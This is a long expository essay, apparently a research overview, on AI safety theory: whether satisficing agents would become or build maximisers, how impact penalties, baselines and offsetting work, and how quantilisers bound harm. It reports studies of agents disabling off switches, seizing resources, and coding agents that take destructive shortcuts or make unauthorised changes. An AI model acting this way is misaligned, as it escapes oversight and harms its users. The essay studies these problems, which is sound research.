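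He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it can eliminate the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where it can raise that outcome's probability and get 1/2 rather than 1/3. So we can't tell which position an agent would prefer without knowing how many of the outcomes it finds acceptable.

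The difficulty shrinks as power becomes more complete. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would have what it needed for almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict for agents with a good chance of gaining such power than for agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give up a lot to try to gain more. He leaves open how likely an AI is to have goals that resemble random ones, and when seeking power would mean taking it from others. It doesn't always mean that. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each would have complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

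These results depend on the agent maximising, because a maximiser can do better from a position with more power. A satisficer that can already make nine clips with its own press doesn't need more power, so it has no reason to run even a small risk to control the factories. It may still seize them if it randomly chooses plan D.

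## Can building or becoming a maximiser count as an acceptable plan?

A satisficer that never chooses plan D could still cause a seizure of the factories if it hands control to a maximiser. Suppose the paperclip agent has another plan, H, in which it builds a clip maximiser or rewrites itself as one. The maximiser has the same options, so it seizes all the factories. Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer able to improve itself would find such a handover an extremely easy way to reach its goal, and concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

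### Why the handover passes

The argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* starts by comparing two agents with the same utility function U. At every decision, the maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So

E[U if a maximiser acts] ≥ E[U if a satisficer acts].

Suppose the satisficer has a plan with an expected utility of at least t. A maximiser in its place could carry out the same plan, and would choose a different one only if it were at least as good. Handing over to a maximiser therefore also has an expected utility of at least t, so it is acceptable.

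One reader doubted the inequality because a satisficer may avoid risks that a maximiser would take. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer may be more cautious, but replied that this caution makes it worse at raising expected utility.

The argument depends on the handover working and losing few clips. With plan D available, neither condition matters much, since H passes at t = 9 even if the attempt to build the maximiser has only about nine chances in a million of working. If plan A were the best available, at 9.6, a handover that lost more than 0.6 of a clip would not pass. Armstrong also allowed for an exception where other agents penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

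The probability rule is harder to satisfy. With p = 0.95, the attempt to build the maximiser must work about 95.1% of the time. Even if it works, a clip maximiser may be the wrong successor, because it would give up 20 certain clips for a 90% chance of an enormous number. The safe successor under this rule is an agent that maximises the probability of making nine clips.

Another reader objected that an agent might want enough of several things, and that maximising one could ruin its chances with another. Armstrong proposed combining the goals into a single utility, the smaller of the two margins above their thresholds. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a plan yields three clips more than the threshold and one spoon fewer, or the reverse. On average the plan exceeds both thresholds by 1, but the smaller margin is always −1. A maximiser of the combined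 utility would prefer a plan that is certain to fall half a unit short of both thresholds.

### Permission without preference

With a single goal, the argument shows that H belongs to the acceptable set. It doesn't show that a satisficer prefers H, because plans A, B and C are also in the set. Armstrong later noted in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) that if one policy has a strictly higher expected utility than another (>), a satisficer's pass-or-fail score for it is at least as high (≥). Maximising is therefore compatible with satisficing, but the satisficer is free to do something else.

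If the agent chose at random from the acceptable plans, adding H would raise the chance that it seizes the factories from one in four to two in five. A maximiser would seize them every time. Armstrong's conclusion that satisficers and maximisers are equally dangerous is justified only if there is a reason to expect the satisficer to choose H.

He wrote that if the original plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximiser is easier. But a threshold on expected utility doesn't rank plans by ease, so an agent would favour the easier plan only if it considered simple plans first or had a separate preference for saving effort.

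The claim about ease is also more plausible for some tasks than others. Running a press is surely easier than building an artificial agent, but if the satisficer can't work out how to do a task, building a cleverer agent might be its first workable idea. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work because building it takes only limited effort, though the AI may then expend an unlimited amount.

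Several readers of the 2011 post asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold would change. Armstrong answered that an agent satisfied with staying as it is would never get anything done. That is true of an agent that is satisfied before it has a plan, but the paperclip agent isn't satisfied at that point, because doing nothing scores 0. Once it has settled on plan A, it has no reason to rewrite itself, because it can run the press and reach 9.6, but it also has no reason to refuse to rewrite itself.

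Armstrong tried to design an agent that would keep satisficing, but couldn't get it to work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the threshold, so that no new information can lower its estimate.

Preventing the agent from changing its own code would not be enough, since it could build a separate maximiser. One commenter thought this was the more realistic danger. A satisficer might build an assistant to gather resources for its task, and the assistant might keep gathering them unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed.

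### A game show that forces a change

A reader called BruceyB described a case in which staying a satisficer is unacceptable by the satisficer's own standard. Sally has a threshold of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down she gets 10.

Sally knows that after winning she would take the 9 clips, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is therefore

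½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 clips and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Rewriting herself as a maximiser meets the threshold, and staying as she is does not.

This holds even if Sally only sometimes takes the first prize. If she would hold out with probability r, her expected utility is 8.5 + r/2, which reaches 9 only when r = 1. Any selection rule that leaves some chance of her accepting the 9 clips therefore keeps her expected utility below 9.

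Armstrong added the case to his post and described becoming a maximiser as the only good strategy. Sally has to change what she would do after winning, but she could do that by raising her threshold to 10 or resolving to refuse the first prize. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that passes a target forward from step to step while keeping it achievable. If Sally used this algorithm, her target of 9 before the toss could become 8 after a loss and 10 after a win.

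A capped utility also removes her incentive to become a maximiser. If clips beyond the ninth count for nothing, winning is worth 9 whichever prize she takes, so a maximiser expects 8.5, just as she does. She can't reach her threshold, and changing wouldn't help. But even with the cap, if the paperclip agent has a threshold of 8.55 on the capped average, it may build a maximiser of that average, which would choose plan D for its score of 8.991.

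### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Sally could also avoid rewriting herself by choosing and following a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation she might face. "Take the 9 clips if I win" scores 8.5, and "refuse them if I win" scores 9. Only the second passes, so she refuses the 9 clips when the host offers them. An agent using *updateless decision theory* chooses in roughly this way, taking the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

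Armstrong inferred that a satisficer of this kind would often already behave like a maximiser. Another reader replied that it stays closer to the original satisficer, because its usual tie-breaking rule still applies whenever several policies pass. A small change to the game supports this reply. If Sally got 9 clips for losing, the two policies would score 9 and 9.5, and she could follow either. She has to act like a maximiser in the original game only because her threshold equals the best possible score.

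Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove in *Understanding Trust* that a maximiser that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its utility depends only on its behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, they construct another that produces the same outward behaviour, and so the same utility, without it. For example, a robot that was going to rewire itself could pretend to use the soldering iron and then act as the rewired robot would have.

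Their theorem doesn't cover satisficers, but the same step works for a threshold. If a self-modifying policy meets the threshold, so does the matching policy without the modification, so the agent never needs to modify itself to meet it. It may still do so, since both policies are acceptable. The assumption about behaviour also rules out Armstrong's exception, in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser, however it acts.

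Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a powerful agent couldn't realistically work out its response to every situation in a single computation. They have to assume that an agent's decisions fit together if it decides one situation at a time. Sally gets into trouble because her decisions don't fit together. Armstrong suggested that a satisficer with limited computing power might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it couldn't calculate all the right policies beforehand.

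### Approving other ways of choosing

Yudkowsky distinguishes two properties of an agent's way of choosing. It is *reflectively consistent* if the agent can approve a successor that chooses the same way, and *reflectively stable* if the agent would approve only such successors. His encyclopedia entry *Reflective stability* gives paperclip maximisers as an example of the second property, because they only try to build other paperclip maximisers.

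A satisficer is usually consistent but not stable. According to Arbital's *Other-izing*, an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least some threshold θ will approve becoming a maximiser if it expects a maximising version of itself to reach θ. It can approve a satisficing successor on the same grounds.

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong goes further and denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent. The two views are compatible because a satisficer's consistency depends on what it expects from a satisficing successor. Running a press gets the paperclip agent past its threshold, so it can approve a successor that does the same. Sally expects only 8.5 from remaining a satisficer, so she can't approve a satisficing successor. Stability, however, fails whenever an agent of some other kind would also reach the threshold.

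That agent could be worse than a satisficer. Plan A exceeds t = 9 by 0.6, so the paperclip agent could accept a successor that runs the new press fifteen times in sixteen and otherwise does nothing. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies a related agent, whose expected utility only has to be within a small amount ε of the best possible. However small ε is, such an agent may modify itself in a way that ruins its later performance, because losses far in the future count for little in its discounted total. If ε is zero, the agent is perfectly rational, and self-modification doesn't reduce its expected utility.

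Handovers can also be much smaller than building a new agent. Arbital points out that a thermostat already forces one part of the world towards a particular temperature. In many steps of the agent's thinking, taking the highest-ranked solution may be as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficer could therefore end up with many maximising parts without deciding to become a maximiser.

### Ruling out the handover

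Armstrong thought that only "exceedingly well programmed criteria" could stop a satisficer from using a variant of the handover. Researchers who want AI systems to accept correction face a similar problem, because a system that accepts correction might build one that doesn't. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes penalising actions that create such successors, but it assumes a known list of those actions. It leaves a full definition of creating an agent to later work, and suggests that for now the list could cover training a neural network on a goal that makes it resist correction. A similar ban on training maximisers wouldn't stop a satisficer from switching on one that somebody else had already trained.

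*Defining a limited satisficer* instead restricts whom the satisficer helps. A proper satisficer for a goal u should not effectively aid a maximiser of u or effectively resist a minimiser of u. Armstrong (2015) sketched a way to achieve this in *Creating a satisficer*. One maximiser designs the satisficer, knowing that it should raise u and lower some other quantity v, but without knowing what either is. A second agent, which mainly wants to raise v, can veto the design. The satisficer then has to achieve u without moving v much in either direction, whatever v turns out to be.

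Jessica Taylor objected that a satisficer could meet this condition while handing control of the world to another agent. It could hold a lottery between a maximiser that raises v and one that lowers it, with odds that leave the expected value of v unchanged. If it did this for almost every possible v, the expected values would hardly change, but the winner would probably have a goal nothing like human values. Armstrong had answered an earlier objection by pointing out that killing or lobotomising everyone would count as a large effect, because it would make a future v-maximiser's task much easier. The lottery is harder to catch because its effects offset each other.

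### Agents that a maximiser would not satisfy

An upper limit on expected utility would rule out plans that simply hand control to a maximiser. A commenter on the 2011 post had already suggested an agent that is satisfied only if it expects between 8 and 11 paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would make more than 11, so the agent would strictly prefer not to become one.

*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, April 2017) develops this idea with a *doubly bounded satisficer*, an agent that wants its expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its utility is the number it picks. Always picking the higher number gives an average of 2/3, and picking at random gives 1/2. If the limits are just below and above 1/2, random choice is acceptable and maximising is not. If they are just below and above 2/3,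 the agent has to maximise or come very close to it.

Other limits require stranger policies. The agent might pick the higher number only when both exceed 1/2, and otherwise pick at random. Armstrong gives the average as 19/48, but it is 25/48. He notes that no natural utility function would make this policy the best.

His second post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, gives an example in which no consistent ranking of the actions meets the agent's target. Three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. Always taking the larger amount averages 8.3, and always taking the smaller averages 1.7. Ranking 5 first averages 3.3 or 6.7, depending on which action ranks second. But an agent that prefers 5 to 0, 10 to 5 and 0 to 10 averages 5. These preferences are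 circular, so the agent isn't maximising any utility function. Choosing at random also averages 5.

These agents generally don't stay as they are. Suppose an agent has three actions, with utilities of 0, 4 and 11, and one becomes unavailable. If it loses the action worth 11, it can't get above 4, so it has a reason to change itself before it learns which action is gone. Armstrong called the design highly unstable and expected it to turn into something else very quickly. Such an agent can also have a reason to avoid information. If it wants its probability for some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video tape would settle the matter, its best move is not to watch the tape.

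An upper limit excludes plan D itself, but not a plan with a small chance of carrying it out. Suppose the paperclip agent must choose a plan that makes between 9 and 11 clips on average. It could choose at random between two actions, with a one in 100,000 chance of building a maximiser that seizes all the factories, and otherwise do nothing. This plan makes 9.99 clips on average, so it is acceptable.

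Armstrong recognised the general problem that the agent can mix an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency. When a commenter asked what would stop it from gathering ever more intelligence and resources to make sure it stayed in range, he replied that nothing would, though nothing required it to either. He thought the design was not really any better than an ordinary satisficer. If outcomes are certain, the agent can even turn itself into a maximiser of a different utility, which is 1 when the result is in range and 0 otherwise. If outcomes are uncertain, that maximiser has the same reason to keep checking endlessly as Bostrom's paperclip counter.

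## Does choosing the plan with the least effort or impact solve the problem?

A target range limits how many clips the agent makes, but not what it does to make them. A designer could instead compare acceptable plans by how much effort they take and how much harm they do. In a comment on *Defining a limited satisficer*, Vaniver suggests measuring both with a function n(x). The agent then solves

minimise n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ u₀.

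The agent accepts a good enough result and gets it with the least effort. Vaniver's example is keeping a room at the right brightness. Adjusting the curtains comes very early in the order of plans, launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never reach it.

Finding the exact minimum can take a lot of computation, which a satisficer is supposed to avoid. Vaniver therefore also describes a variant that takes less computation, in which the agent considers plans in a *generally* rising order of n and takes the first acceptable one. Even a rough order limits how many resources the chosen plan can use. If the agent never considers a plan before one that uses less than a tenth of the resources, its choice will use at most ten times the minimum needed for an acceptable plan. If that minimum is 1 unit,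 the agent might use 10, but not 1,000,000.

### Least resources in the paperclip case

If n is simply the resources a plan uses, the rule gives these results for the seven plans, including D2, which seizes all the factories to make ten clips:

| Test | Acceptable plans and resources used | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at least 9 | C (1), A (2), B (4), D and D2 (1,000,000 each) | C: raffle ticket |
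| Probability of success at least 0.95 | E (1), A (2), B (4), D and D2 (1,000,000 each) | E: old press |
| Both | A (2), B (4), D and D2 (1,000,000 each) | A: new press |

An agent following the least-resources rule never chooses the factories, not even D2, which the just-enough rule would have chosen. But with the expected-utility test, it always buys a raffle ticket that almost always loses, whereas an agent choosing at random from the acceptable plans would buy the ticket one time in five. Long shots often take few resources, so the least-resources rule makes the weakness of the expected-utility test worse.

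An agent following this rule also can't turn down a task. With t = 11, plan D is the only acceptable plan, so the agent chooses it as the one with the least effort or impact. Armstrong wanted an agent that would rather leave its goal unmet than make a mess. Such an agent needs a maximum for n as well as a minimum for u.

Some researchers set the threshold relative to the best possible performance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent reduces side effects within a *slack*, an allowed loss of task performance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar way to train agents, which improves a second objective while keeping the first within a tolerance of the level already reached. Such a threshold would be dangerous for an agent that counts clips without limit. The best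 plan averages 999,000 clips, so a 10% slack sets the threshold at 899,100, and only D passes. If clips beyond the ninth don't count, the old press passes with a 5% slack, and the agent chooses it because it uses the fewest resources.

The agent in Nayebi's (2025) *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds up five scores, weighted so that obedience, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness and low impact all take priority over task reward. If impact were measured by resources used, a paperclip agent with these priorities would do nothing, since every other plan uses some resources. Nayebi instead measures changes in a chosen set of other goals, so the agent can still do a task that affects none of them.

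### Armstrong's limited satisficer

Resources are only a rough guide to what people care about, and Armstrong tried to define a small effect without listing everything that matters. His 2015 requirements involve many hypothetical agents, each of which maximises some quantity v. Such a maximiser should gain little by converting the satisficer to its own goal or by bargaining with it. The maximiser should also learn little about the future from the satisficer's existence, which should barely change the amount of v the maximiser can expect. The satisficer should also avoid large impacts for small gains in its own utility. An agent that has seized every factory fails the first requirement, because a car maximiser would gain a great deal by converting it.

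In *Creating a satisficer*, the agent that designs the satisficer wants to maximise u − v, and the second agent, which holds the veto, wants to maximise εu + v for some very small ε. A commenter worked out what this allows. If the satisficer changes u by Δu and v by Δv, the designer gains only if Δu > Δv, and the second agent approves only if εΔu > −Δv. Together these give

−εΔu < Δv < Δu.

With ε = 0.01, a satisficer that raises u by 1 must either lower v by less than 0.01 or raise it by less than 1. The designer has to meet these limits without knowing v. Armstrong expected this to favour designs that use few resources, because using many is likely to disturb v, whatever v is. He also required u to have a maximum that is easy to approach, such as a u that reaches 1 when at least one clip is made. Otherwise, the designer might offer a maximiser of u, which the second agent would accept because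 it raised u so much.

The limits also block helpful side effects. The same commenter imagined a mail robot that would deliver one fewer letter to save one blind pedestrian from a truck, but not to save two, because saving two would change v too much. Armstrong replied that v is more likely to be nasty than nice, so nobody should want the satisficer to raise it much either. The commenter also doubted that ignorance of v could achieve so much, since the result depends on which quantities the designer considers possible. Armstrong again answered that killing many people would count as a large effect.

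Another commenter proposed dropping the two agents and maximising

E[u] − (E[v] − v₀)²,

where v₀ is the expected value of v if the agent does nothing. The designer can add a term for each v of interest. This is simpler, but it doesn't penalise Taylor's lottery either, because the lottery can leave E[v] exactly at v₀.

### How an impact measure works

The simpler formula is close to what researchers call an impact measure, a score for how much a plan changes the world beyond its task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that a general definition of low impact could keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal was dangerous. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual form for an agent that learns from rewards:

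total reward = r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the *baseline* state used for comparison. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Their own measure, relative reachability, asks which states x the agent could still get to:

d = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

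The reachability of state x from state s, R(s; x), is 1 if the agent is already in x and 0 if it can never get there from s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, puts more states out of reach than pushing it sideways, so the agent pushes it sideways even though that route is slightly longer. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

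Turner's *attainable utility preservation* replaces states with a set of other goals:

d = average over goals g of |V_g(s′) − V_g(s)|,

where V_g(s) is how well the agent could do at goal g if it started from s. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner explains the hope behind this. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals should also keep its ability to pursue the right one, so people can still correct a mistake in its instructions.

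The two formulas differ in whether they penalise gaining power. Suppose that seizing the factories raises the agent's attainable score on cars, spoons and bicycles from 0.1 to 0.9 each. Attainable utility preservation gives a penalty of 0.8, because it counts gains as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it gives no penalty for new abilities. Krakovna and colleagues saw a similar difference in a test where the agent could disable its off switch. With one common baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. But penalising gains can also stop an agent from making useful changes.

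*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that both measures track the agent's own options. Harm to people near the factories counts only if it changes what the agent could do later. Turner showed that the method reduces side effects in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, but he did not claim to have a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

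Setting the penalty weight is also difficult. Suppose the paperclip agent maximises expected clips minus β times the resources it uses. If β is below about 0.999, it seizes the factories. Between 0.999 and 10 it buys the raffle ticket, and above 10 it does nothing. If plan D made ten million clips, the middle range would shrink to between about 9.99 and 10. A cautious designer who started with a high β and lowered it from 10.05 to 9.95 would skip that range, and the agent would go from doing nothing to seizing the factories.

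Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn of this kind of jump in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, and credit Armstrong and Levinstein with noticing how narrow the useful range can be. A ceiling on utility makes the range much wider. If clips beyond the ninth add no utility, the agent runs a press for any β from 0.0000001 to 8.6.

### Compared with what?

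An impact measure also needs a baseline, and researchers disagree about which to use. Krakovna and colleagues tested the obvious choice, the state of the world when the agent starts, in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Under either of the two measures above, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

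Comparing the world with a baseline, what would have happened if the agent had never acted, avoids this but causes another problem. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. With this baseline, many versions of the agent removed the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it breaks in the baseline. Researchers call this *offsetting*. A paperclip agent could offset by making ten clips and then melting them down. *Low impact*, another entry in Arbital, gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate where it was.

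The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its *latest* action. Combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, it avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests. However, it also removes the incentive for offsetting that people would want. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In 2021, they considered offsetting to be an unsolved problem.

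Doing nothing is not always safe either. An agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if an agent's impact is measured against a baseline of doing nothing, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline already includes a crash. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that existing measures require the agent's surroundings to be observable, while advanced agents can work in places that nobody can fully observe.

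### When the cheap plan is the harmful one

Effort is easier to measure than impact, but it may have little to do with harm. A commenter on *Creating a satisficer* observed that sending a text message takes an AI almost no effort, yet the recipient might then affect a great many people. An agent that minimises resources also leaves the safety guard off the press, because the guard uses resources and makes no extra clips. Slater objects to effort-based ethics because a murder can be slightly less work than a harmless alternative, and the same objection applies to machines.

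Measuring physical impact doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight leaves the plant idle and at a lower weight the plant may still release toxic waste.

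Current coding agents sometimes take destructive shortcuts of this kind. In an example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text twice if it runs again. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the source file, which takes one short command. On 150 such tasks, recent agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without the harm the researchers were testing for. These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers had altered the tasks until an agent did damage.

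*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Some of these changes were unnecessary extras, such as replying to a customer and also commenting on an internal ticket. A least-effort rule would discourage such extras. But the highest rate, 38.8%, came from ambiguous requests, where a model might forward one of two emails with the same subject instead of asking which one the user meant. Guessing takes less work than asking, so a least-effort rule could make models guess more often.

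Telling the agent what it may change can help more directly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't spell out what the user had authorised, and in none when it did. They suspect that the agent was matching the wording of the permission rather than working out its limits, so it may still overstep limits that nobody has written down.

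### Trying too hard to have no effect

An agent that minimises impact is still a maximiser. Arbital warns that it would push its measured impact as close to zero as possible, and so would tend to find any flaw in the measure. *Low impact* lists some possible results. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been without the agent, or alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had never acted. It might also set up a system to control the weather, so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

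An impact penalty can also fail to deter harmful plans. Any action eventually changes the weather, so a crude measure might already give every plan the maximum penalty. Causing a hurricane on purpose would then add nothing to the agent's penalty. And if two AIs are each ready to take over the other's task, each can calculate that the task would get done without it and count its own impact as almost zero.

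An agent that is allowed to do nothing can avoid most of this by doing nothing. Vaniver's rule doesn't allow that, because it requires the agent to reach u₀. Every way of making nine clips has some effect, which a capable agent could try to cancel. Whether it would go as far as controlling the weather depends on the impact measure. If the measure counts a weather-control system as a large change, the agent has a reason not to build one.

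A commenter on the entry preferred letting the AI learn which changes people would object to, arguing that an AI that can recognise a big change could at least predict that it might be important, and ask people about it. The reply was that people may not be able to check enough actions. If ten checkers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, they will miss a catastrophic action that the AI ranks as the thousandth most worrying.

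### Putting a threshold on impact too

Arbital's answer to the excessive effort is to want the impact "pretty low" and leave it at that. The agent then accepts any plan with

EU(x) ≥ t and n(x) ≤ c.

With t = 9 and a cap of c = 5 units, this test accepts A, B and C. The probability rule with the same cap accepts A, B and E. Both tests reject D and D2, but each leaves three plans, so the agent again needs a rule for choosing among them. Choosing the plan with the lowest n would bring back the pressure to exploit flaws in the measure.

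The new set is safer than the old one as long as n counts the right things, and mistakes in n also do less harm under a threshold than when the agent minimises n. Suppose the agent could send a message that tricks every factory owner into handing over control, and that n is only 0.5 units for this plan because it leaves out what other people do. An agent that minimises n would always send the message. Now suppose an agent with the two thresholds uses the earlier plan generator, but the generator proposes the message 0.1% of the time in place of D. Since 20% of its proposals are acceptable, the agent sends the message in 0.5% of cases. This advantage depends on the generator rarely proposing such plans, which the cap does not ensure.

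### Chance-constrained optimisation

Engineers who plan under uncertainty have a standard way of combining a required probability with an explicit objective, called *chance-constrained optimisation*. For the paperclip task, it could take the form

minimise resources(x) subject to P(at least 9 clips) ≥ 0.95.

The solution is the old press. This is Vaniver's rule with the probability test and resources as n. A satisficer has the same constraint but no objective, so its choice remains open. Adding an objective settles the choice, but the chosen plan may be good or bad. If the designer asks for the most expected clips instead of the fewest resources, the same constraint leads to plan D.

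A second constraint can limit the chance of harm. In the earlier example, the new press met the probability rule despite a 4% risk of starting a fire. Requiring P(fire) ≤ 0.01 would rule it out. But this constraint doesn't account for how severe a fire is, so a 1% chance of burning down the town is as acceptable as a 1% chance of scorching a bench.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to control bad outcomes over a long run of decisions by raising the penalty weight after each bad outcome and lowering it after good ones. In the paper's experiments, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the chosen target. This is useful when people can undo the mistakes, but a limit on the long-run rate offers little protection if the first bad outcome is that the agent seizes every factory.

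An agent that minimises the resources it uses will also tend to take as much risk as the constraint allows. If each inspection of the press uses resources and lowers the chance of a fire, the agent will skip inspections until that chance is as close to the 1% limit as it can get. A designer should therefore set the limit expecting the actual risk to be close to it rather than well below it.

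## What is gained by sampling from plans people would make?

With thresholds on both utility and impact, the agent rarely sent the harmful message only because its generator rarely proposed it. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser (2015) is designed to keep harmful plans dependably rare by sampling from a *base distribution* that people trust to be fairly safe, such as the plans people would make themselves. The agent ranks these plans by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so common plans remain more likely than rare ones. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the plans people might make.

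MIRI presented quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing. In its example, an AI is asked to cure cancer. Spreading another terminal illness might reduce cancer rates and score well, but people would almost never plan this, so a quantiliser would be unlikely to choose it.

### The top tenth of the paperclip plans

Suppose people who need nine paperclips would choose the six plans with the probabilities in the second column. The next two columns show the results for a quantiliser with q = 0.1, ranking plans by expected utility in the third column and by probability of success in the fourth. The last column shows people's plans after removing those that fail the expected-utility rule with t = 9.

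| Plan | Base distribution | Top 10% by expected utility | Top 10% by probability of success | Only plans with expected utility of at least 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: new press | 50% | 0 | 0 | 66.6% |
| B: new press with a check | 20% | 49% | 99% | 26.6% |
| C: raffle ticket | 5% | 50% | 0 | 6.7% |
| D: all factories | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.13% |
| E: old press | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F: nothing | 9.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

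Ranked by expected utility, the top 10% of the base probability consists of 0.1 percentage points from plan D, 5 from C and the remaining 4.9 from B. Dividing these shares by 0.1 gives probabilities of 1% for D, 50% for C and 49% for B. Turner writes the same rule with a cutoff M, the lowest utility that base plans exceed with a probability of at most q, which is 9.9 here. Plans above M get their base probability divided by q, and plans exactly at M share the remaining probability.

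If the agent ranks plans by expected utility, it buys a raffle ticket half the time, because long shots rank high. If it ranks them by probability of success, it never buys the ticket and almost always chooses the checked press. It has a 1% chance of choosing Plan D under either ranking.

### A limit on harm that nobody has described

Write b(x) for the base probability of plan x and Q(x) for the quantiliser's. Since the agent at most divides a plan's probability by q,

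Q(x) ≤ b(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be the harm that plan x does beyond anything the utility function counts, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all plans gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under b.

A 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most ten times as harmful, on average, as people acting alone, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. If it is the resources used, people's plans use about 1,002 units on average, nearly all from the rare seizures. The 0.1-quantiliser that ranks by expected utility uses about 10,002, just under the limit of 10,020, while a maximiser uses 1,000,000. However, the guarantee is relative, so it is reassuring only if the base distribution is far safer than we need. In this example, the quantiliser still has a 1% chance of seizing every factory, which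 is alarming.

Taylor also proved that no other rule can get more expected utility with the same guarantee on harm, if the designer knows only that harm is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. If a rule makes some plan x more than 1/q times as likely as people do, all the harm might lie in that plan, with c(x) = k/b(x). The base average is then exactly k, but the rule's average exceeds k/q. To guarantee an average of at most k/q, a rule must therefore give every plan a probability of at most b(x)/q. A quantiliser gets the most expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-ranked plan its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

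A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* asked why the agent should choose at random instead of always taking a particular plan, such as the one at the 95th percentile. If people's plans were spread evenly over a million variations, always choosing the same one would make it a million times as likely as it was among people, and all the hidden harm might be in that one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the same point about agents that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations, which also tend to settle on a single action, so their losses may have no limit.

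Carey also considers plans that can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Quantilising gives the best guarantee when the benefits are limited and the harms are not. When the harms are limited and the benefits are not, either maximising or imitating people gives a better guarantee. When neither is limited, only exact imitation guarantees anything. In *When to use quantilization*, a less technical account, Carey considers this last case the appropriate model for a fully general autonomous agent, whose actions might have enormous benefits or harms.

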